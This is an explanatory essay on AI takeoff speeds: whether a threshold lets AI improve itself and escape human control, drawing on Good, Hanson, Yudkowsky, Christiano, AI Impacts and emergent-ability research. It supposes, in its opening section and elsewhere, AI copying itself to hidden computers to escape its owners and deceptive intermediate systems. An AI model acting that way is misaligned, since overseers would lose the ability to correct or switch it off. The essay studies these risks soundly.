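# Is there a threshold between today's AI and AI that can improve itself and escape human control?

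## The question and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and researchers disagree about how it will continue to develop. Some expect a continuum, with each generation of systems somewhat better than the last, up to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Others expect a critical point along the way, after which AI would improve itself, each improvement would make the next one easier, and the people who built the system could soon lose the ability to correct it or switch it off.

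The answer affects what people should do now, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If the change comes gradually, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments have time to react, so it makes sense to build influence over companies and states. If it comes suddenly, researchers need to have safety methods ready beforehand, without refining them by trial and error on the systems they are meant to control.

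The idea of a critical point combines two events that could happen separately. An AI might do all of a company's research and still obey the company. Another might escape its owners' control by copying itself to computers they do not know about, but never produce a better AI. Writers usually treat the two together because very fast improvement would leave people little time to notice a fault and fix it.

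### How a model gets better

A current AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters automatically. In the first stage, a computer gives the network pieces of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as fixing code or solving a math problem. A person, a program or another model scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful kinds more likely.

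An AI model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. A model in daily use can take notes and use tools, but it does not become more capable by reasoning about itself. Most large gains come from a new round of training, which developers have to design and pay for.

Those gains come mainly from compute, better algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a given level of ability takes less compute to reach. A report by Tom Davidson for the foundation Open Philanthropy combines compute and algorithmic efficiency in a single quantity, "effective compute", so a method that halves the compute needed counts the same as twice as many chips. All of this depends on human researchers, who think of experiments, write the code, interpret the results and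 decide what goes into the next model.

Self-improvement enters mainly through that last group. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing research that produces better AI, which then does better research, though people may still take part. A realistic picture of RSI today is a model that does the work of an AI company's staff, followed by a successor that does it better. The older picture of a program that rewrites its own source code fits today's systems badly, since most of a model's abilities depend on parameters that no one wrote and few can interpret. If progress kept speeding up through RSI without more compute or more human researchers, it would be a self-sustaining acceleration. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which RSI drives very rapid growth in AI ability.

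### Two yardsticks

Researchers mostly track AI ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and someone has to write a harder one. This makes it difficult to measure several years of progress on a single scale. Two measures are meant to solve this problem.

The first is the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. METR records how long skilled people take to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models try the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a time horizon of eight hours therefore succeeds on only about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours,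 though it may need just minutes to do them. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This means yearly growth has risen from a little more than threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the observed results. This puts two AIs on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other AIs link their benchmarks. The zero point is set by convention, so scores can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio.

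Both measures track what AI can do under test conditions, and a smooth trend on either would not settle the dispute. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

This is a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in outcome. A discontinuity is a jump in that quantity itself, far above what its earlier trend would have predicted. People on both sides of the debate have used "sudden" to mean either one, which causes a fair part of their disagreement.

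### A machine that designs machines

The worry that machines could escape human control is almost as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces it to a 1951 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, who had compared a mind to an atomic pile the year before. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

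Turing gave no detailed mechanism, but the British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, supplied one. Muehlhauser dates Good's first version to 1959. Good then gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*. He published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

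Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good says there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some collections of quotations leave out that condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the whole sentence.

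Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. He starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and it is hard to deny that such a machine would also be the best designer of machines. He does not establish how fast the explosion would go, or whether each round of improvement would be harder than the one before. Nor does he consider the period as machines approach that level, when they are good at some parts of design and poor at others. Most of the debate since has been about that period. A machine that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at poetry could also start the process without meeting his definition.

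Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he considered it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better. He declined to speculate about the design of later ones, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

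### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held the first long debate about Good's idea in dozens of blog posts in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the moment an AI's abilities begin to grow very rapidly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over how likely a single AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

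Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet the team had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, when it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

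He drew a similar lesson from economic history. By his count, growth has sped up greatly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and the gains spread more equally each time. He expected another such jump, probably from computer emulations of human brains. It might be very fast by present standards, but it would happen across a whole economy of competing firms and machines, and no single project would leave everyone else behind.

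Yudkowsky thought economic history was the wrong place to look, because throughout it the thing doing the improving had stayed nearly the same. Natural selection produced ever more complicated animals, but the animals hardly changed how natural selection worked. People built up science and technology with the same brain that the first farmers had. An AI able to redesign itself would change the thing doing the improving. A weak AI could not improve itself enough to matter, but if it were strong enough, each gain in ability would also make it better at improving itself. He expected the AI's ability to stay flat below a certain threshold and to go "FOOM", or rise extremely fast, above it.

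Yudkowsky was less definite about the speed than his reputation suggests. He objected when Hanson described him as expecting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had advanced nanotechnology. He wrote that his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years instead of a week.

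Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed AI that programmers would write by hand and brains that engineers would copy, and neither man foresaw the different route that led to the models of 2026. Yudkowsky has been closer on timing, since Hanson accepted the view of older AI researchers that success by direct programming lay many decades off. But Hanson looks more accurate about what makes a system capable. In 2011 he wrote that future superintelligences would owe their powers mainly to vast mental content and computing resources, and only in small part to clever new designs. Today's models do depend on huge amounts of data and compute.

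### Takeoff speeds

A decade later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, stated the gradual view in a form that people could in principle check. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) asked whether this period would look more like a breakthrough within a small group or a continuous acceleration spread across the world. He thought the second more likely and called it slow takeoff. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

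Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by today's standards. Alexander says the world economy now takes about 25 years to double, which means growth of roughly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano argued that AI just short of the most powerful kind would already have enormous effects, so the world would be changing very quickly before any superintelligence existed. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

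In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, and he and Christiano then discussed it directly (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). The economic test did not suit his view, because he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until everyone abruptly died, with no stage of wild prosperity in between. He conceded that, whatever happened, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that led up to it. But he rejected the inference that an AI with 95 percent of the technology must have had even a tenth of the effect. "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways", he wrote. The debate had shifted since 2008, and much of it was now about whether smooth progress in the technology would have smooth consequences.

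### Into public argument

The dispute took place mainly on specialist blogs and forums until September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, it will escape control and humanity will die. Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book.

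*The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026), a guide to arguing with relatives at Thanksgiving 2026, lists "Is recursive self-improvement coming in 2027?" alongside chip sales to China and the fate of millions of jobs. Lee and Thompson define recursive self-improvement (RSI) more narrowly than many researchers do, as a threshold past which AI could make itself better "without human intervention". They list three signs that this threshold is near: AI writes better code every few months, it is moving from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and engineers are handing over more of their work with no loss of quality. These are all matters of degree, and none marks an obvious point at which a threshold would lie.

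In the same week, the philosopher Williams wrote that many people in AI and AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence to follow quickly, and the world to change radically soon after. He leans towards the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments count only against the predicted speed and scale of these changes, not their direction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI will at some point become able to escape human control, and that the weaker systems before it will give little usable warning. Christiano thinks that somewhat weaker AI will already have transformed the economy by the time the most powerful kind arrives. Hanson expects fast growth shared among many competitors, with no single system pulling far ahead of the rest. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work),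 rejects the search for a critical point. It argues that no capability threshold is particularly significant and that crossing one would have no immediate effect on the world.

Davidson is among those who expect AI progress to be continuous and very fast. In his report's model, ability rises smoothly with effective compute, but it takes only about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

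## What a discontinuity is, and how often technologies have shown one

The changes Davidson forecasts would feel sudden to almost anyone who lived through them, yet no quantity in the forecast jumps. "Discontinuous" can mean at least five different things in this debate, and an invented example helps distinguish them.

Suppose an AI system looks for fractures in X-rays. In its first year it misses 64 of every thousand fractures, and the number halves every year, to 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. The law lets hospitals use the system without a doctor once it misses fewer than 5 in a thousand, which happens in year five.

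| Sense | Meaning | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in a measured trend | One step takes a measure far above what its earlier trend predicted | No. Anyone who extended the line in year three would have predicted 4 misses in year five |
| Change in slope | The measure starts to improve at a lastingly different rate | No. The misses halve every year |
| Threshold effect | A small, smooth change in a cause produces a large change in an outcome | Yes. The share of X-rays that no doctor looks at goes from zero to nearly all |
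| Difference in kind | The new thing works in another way, or does something its predecessors could not do at all | No. It is the same network with more training |
| Sudden change in consequences | People's lives change within a short time, whatever the cause | Yes. Hospitals dismiss most of their radiologists within months |

Different small changes to the story would each change one of these answers. If a new design had cut the misses from 8 to 1 within a year, the system would have made three years' progress in one, which is a jump in the trend. If the misses had begun to fall by three quarters a year, the slope would have changed, even if no single year looked dramatic. And if hospitals had kept their radiologists on for other work, the law would have changed who reads X-rays just as much, but the consequences would have been far milder.

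Whether a curve looks smooth also depends on how it is plotted. The share of fractures found rises from 93.6 percent to 96.8, 98.4, 99.2 and 99.6, which looks like progress running out. The share missed halves at each step, so it falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A difference in kind is even harder to identify, because no measurement settles it. People will disagree about whether a machine that works unsupervised is a new sort of thing or last year's machine with fewer mistakes.

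### Speed and continuity

A continuous curve can rise extremely fast. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, compares two drawings of a cliff. One is a step, where the value changes at a single instant. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep slope. If AI progress follows a slope, there will always be intermediate systems, such as an AI that reasons generally but only within limits, or one that tries to deceive people and is bad at it. Researchers could learn from these systems and would probably get more than one attempt at making AI safe.

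Readers of the essay objected that fast enough continuous progress is as bad as a sudden jump. One imagined a new learning algorithm that takes a system from nothing to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours of training, and to superintelligence in the next 24. Kulveit replied that developers who monitored the training could still stop it near human level. That is true, but it assumes that they are monitoring it, that their tests work and that they want to stop. Intermediate systems are useful only if people have time to study them and act on what they find.

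Jumps can also happen in a field that moves slowly overall. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the tallest human structures. The record height took about seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, and within about a century they had reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

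Christiano's economic test of speed is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expected that it would, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. He reasoned that AI able to make the economy grow by perhaps 50 percent a year would come before AI able to make it grow by 100 percent, probably by years. He put about 30 percent on the fast case, in which the four-year doubling does not come first, and 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes.

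An economy can fail this test without any break in the pattern of its growth. Suppose the growth rate has long been 3 percent a year and then doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent. Output more than doubles over those last four years, before it has doubled in any single year, so Christiano would call this slow. Now suppose the growth rate quadruples every year instead, from 3 percent to 12, 48 and 192. Output nearly triples in the year of 192 percent growth but rises by only 76 percent over the four years before it, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff.

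World output may also be a poor measure of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to show in the total, and by the time it does show, AI may be close to transforming everything. The technology would then have developed gradually even though the economic figures rose suddenly. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked with the research group AI Impacts, also argues that people overrate world output as a measure of takeoff speed.

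World output may already have failed the test, though at a much slower pace. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for cases in which it doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one around 9000 BC, near the beginning of farming. The 300 years after 1300 came close but do not strictly count, because output had already doubled once within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Figures for such remote times rest largely on estimates of population. Christiano was somewhat sceptical of them and suspected that later revisions would make the accelerations look less sharp, but he accepted that he had been wrong to think his fast case would be unprecedented.

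### Measuring a jump in years

Ships and explosives have no unit in common, so comparing their jumps takes some ingenuity. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020, AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For a trend that rises by a steady amount, the calculation is

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years since the last value.

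Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) illustrates a discontinuity with the George Washington Bridge in New York. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres to 564, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 130 years at the old rate.

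Nuclear weapons made a far bigger jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. According to Grace, this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first atomic bombs in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence there was weak.

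The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Many of these came from patchy records where the earlier trend was hard to determine, so the researchers judged case by case which jumps clearly broke with the past, and called those robust. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in a trend.

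Those figures overstate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. The jumps were also concentrated in trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The researchers counted no large jumps in the six trends in how well a product did its main job.

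This pattern fits Christiano's view that people seldom miss big gains in things they badly want to improve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any before it, but size is only one feature of a ship, and it failed commercially. The atomic bomb's jump was also in a single feature, energy per kilogram, yet it changed the world.

The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a discontinuity depends on the curve used to predict progress. If ships had been growing by a steady percentage each year, it arrived about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships did not keep to the curve, and by many measures nobody built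 a bigger one than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincided with jumps. Grace found such changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The rate of progress also rose, from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. Grace calls the link a quick observation that someone should check. If the link holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

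Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image recognition contest helped start the present boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was just two years long.

Ten years is a very high bar for AI, however. The time horizon of AI models has recently doubled every three to four months. A model that arrived three years early would not count even as a moderate jump, but it could handle tasks between 500 and 4,000 times as long as people expected. AI Impacts' results are therefore good evidence that jumps of a century are rare, but little evidence about jumps of two or three years, which might be enough to overwhelm any safety plan.

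### Measures that start from zero

The study also excludes the first appearance of anything new. The number of such things goes from zero to one, and no earlier rate of progress can be compared with that. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of these scooters in the world rose by infinitely many years' worth of progress. This happens with every new product and is usually of no interest, so AI Impacts treats it separately.

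If some important AI ability went from nothing to a high level in one step, that might matter a great deal. New technologies start high on some measures. The first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that from insect-sized flying machines. AI Impacts replies that width was never important. If a new ability were important, people would already have been pursuing the same goal by other means, and some broader measure of their success would jump too. For instance, an AI that could suddenly transform the economy would also show up as a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit.

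The atomic bomb fits this reply. The number of cities that a single bomb could destroy went from zero to one in 1945, and a much older measure, energy per kilogram, jumped at the same time. But someone has to be tracking the right broad measure, and AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad ones.

### The Wright Flyer

Both sides of the debate have used the aeroplane as an example. Christiano's general rule is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people want the thing, someone will make the worse version first. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer seems to fit this rule. It could barely fly, and engineers had to improve the design enormously before aeroplanes were useful for travel.

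Christiano thinks this also explains how the Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone else. A machine with little immediate value attracts few inventors, which leaves large gains for a small team to find. As the machine becomes valuable, an industry forms around it and big leaps become rare. AI is already a huge industry, so he expects it to advance in small steps. But the argument depends on how broadly one defines the field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many were working on balloons and airships.

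Yudkowsky answered that the Wrights' earlier machines were gliders, not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. The gliders had much of the technology but could not stay up under their own power. They illustrate his claim that 95 percent of the technology may not produce even a tenth of the effect. His other example was the nuclear pile, which produces little until its reproduction number, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, passes one.

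The later history of flight partly supports each of them. The record speed of aeroplanes rose steadily. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in a converted bomber, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. For the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean, their flight was a jump of 351 years.

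Grace explains the leap in the Atlantic speed record by aeroplanes' limited range. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners would average in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing took at least 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they had made sixteen years of steady gains in speed, which all entered the record at once. Aeroplanes did begin weak and improve gradually, as Christiano says, but passing the range threshold still made ships uncompetitive in a day.

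People could have predicted this. The intercontinental missile of 1957 was even easier to predict, since a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rocket speeds climb could have predicted that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets reached that speed. Christiano argues more generally that new technologies are usually worse than the old ones for a while, so observers can follow two smooth curves and estimate where they will cross.

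Such a forecast requires knowing where the threshold is. Engineers in 1910 knew how wide the Atlantic was, but nobody knows how much ability an AI would need to improve itself without people, or to escape their control. Without that number, forecasters cannot tell from a smooth curve when AI would reach the threshold.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to drawing any lesson from a list of past inventions. The first atomic bombs were crude compared with later ones, yet they destroyed cities. How much a first version can do depends on the physics of that particular device, so he saw little point in averaging over steam engines and telescopes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a newly discovered source of energy had given people a specific reason to expect the bomb to be exceptional. He saw no equivalent reason for AI, so he would start from a base rate for abrupt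 change of about 5 percent. Bensinger offered the human mind as such a reason, since it is a form of general intelligence that has already taken over the world.

Shah has the stronger argument about method. A base rate is the right place to start, and anyone who expects an exception should give a reason for it. But that reason can come from the technology itself, and a hundred examples of gradual progress in shipping or bridge building would not refute it.

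### How far evidence shifts expectations

Kulveit doubts that examples like these will change many minds, partly because clever people can usually reinterpret an awkward observation to fit the view they already hold. He believes that expectations about continuity underlie a large share of all disagreements over AI safety, not only those about the speed of takeoff, and that these expectations come more from the way people do mathematics than from anything they have observed. He compares such an intuition to a neural network trained on a lifetime of technical reasoning, which a few new data points will hardly change.

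Whether AI progress looks like a jump can depend on what it is plotted against. Kulveit mentions AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind programs that overtook the best human players of the board game Go. Their progress looks like a jump when plotted by date, but much less so when plotted against the effort that went into learning. According to one reader of his essay, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curve through AI progress after the fact, but doubt that the curve will have much practical importance.

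Kulveit says these views hardly change, and cites how little Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions converged between Christiano's 2018 essay and their 2021 debate. The same reader doubted that the two had discussed takeoff speeds at all in between, which would make this a weaker example.

Grace had thought that large jumps hardly ever happened, because good examples were hard to find. Her team then found many in places where it had not been looking, and she concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

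## Sudden abilities in smoothly growing models

Language models offer a more direct test than ships or bridges, because developers build the same kind of network at many sizes. One measure of these models improves so regularly that developers can predict it, but some of their abilities seem to appear all at once.

### Scaling laws

The regular measure is the model's prediction error, called the loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 90 percent gives 0.11. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

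As models grow, the average loss falls along a curve known as a scaling law. In its simplest form,

loss = (c ÷ N)^a,

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants that researchers fit to their results. Every tenfold increase in size then divides the loss by the same factor. If a is 0.1, for instance, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about a fifth. Similar laws hold for compute and for the amount of training data. As Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, researchers have traced such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the line and estimate the loss of a far larger one before paying for it.

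But users want a model that can add numbers or fix a program, and the scaling law does not predict how large a model must be to do either.

### The 2022 finding and the 2023 reply

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered dozens of examples and plotted the scores against training compute. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

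Experts could misread a model's failure before such a jump. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, performed at chance on a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's later PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance without that design change.

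In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model earns a point only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability p^5. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. On a short test, the model could easily score zero when p is 50 percent.

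They tested this idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting the wrong tokens in each, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. Jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules, and two rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct choice first. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with a rule based on the probability the model gave each choice, its jumps disappeared. They also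 deliberately produced jumps in image networks that were improving smoothly, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six of their tasks improved even in models whose scores were near chance. They did not think this explained everything, because it gave no way to predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have some truly emergent abilities. Still, their results are strong evidence that a test score can jump without a sudden change in the model itself.

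### A hundred steps in a row

Some tasks outside the laboratory are all-or-nothing. Suppose an AI has to move a company's records to a new database in 100 steps, and any wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the hundredth power.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
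|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The improvement from 95 to 99 percent looks modest in a test of single steps, but on the 100-step task the AI goes from succeeding about once in 170 attempts to more than once in three. At 99.9 percent it usually succeeds, and the company can start to hand the work over.

The company has no use for a database that is 95 percent correct, so a more lenient scoring rule would not help it. The ability grew smoothly, which makes this a threshold effect rather than a discontinuity, but the threshold is still real for the user. Someone who had tracked the errors per step could have predicted it.

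The same arithmetic helps explain METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. With a small, constant error rate, that length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The length at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time is about 0.22 divided by the error rate, so it should stay at roughly a third of the 50 percent horizon. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, noted that the two had long moved together but that the 50 percent horizon had recently grown faster. Some suspected noise in the newest estimates. One reader observed that users need the higher reliability when they cannot easily check the result or when failure would have serious consequences.

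Unlike in this model, errors in real work are often not independent, because one misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step. But an AI that notices a mistake can often undo it. If an AI that is 99 percent reliable per step learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, it becomes 99.9 percent reliable, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A single new skill could therefore make an AI much better at every long task.

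### Changes inside the network

Later studies found jumps that remain even when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports testing models on MMLU and a second exam at many points during training. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. The same was true of two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

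Near such a level, whether a model gains an ability depends partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models mastering the longer sums and others failing. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A continuous measure of error showed the same two clusters.

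Researchers who train only one model at each size may therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which no model could do the longer sums, but most models did not succeed until they were well above it. Companies cannot train a frontier model hundreds of times to learn its odds of gaining an ability, so the ability can surprise them even if those odds rise smoothly with size.

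Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind a jump in ability. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple copying task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The network's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token influences the prediction, changed at the same moment. Several parts of it that had spread their weight almost evenly over the text now concentrated on the few tokens that mattered.

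Baherwani and colleagues then transplanted these attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one. This alone recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average and more reliably.

Their experiments also suggest how sudden learning can add up to a smooth curve. In an artificial task with 16 separate outputs, the model learned the rule for each output abruptly, at a different time. A language model has to learn far more such rules, and if it learns them at different times, its overall performance improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues considered a similar idea worth studying.

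These findings, mostly from narrow skills in models far smaller than those of 2026, suggest that the scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. AI research requires many skills, so if models acquire them at different times, overall research ability should rise gradually even if each skill arrives suddenly. The main exception would be a skill whose absence limits all the others, such as the ability to catch errors in the 100-step task.

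Developers could still miss a jump in one dangerous skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that tests on a partly trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. It adds that behaviour can change abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. If so, researchers who can recognise the mechanism might get a warning that ordinary tests would not give.

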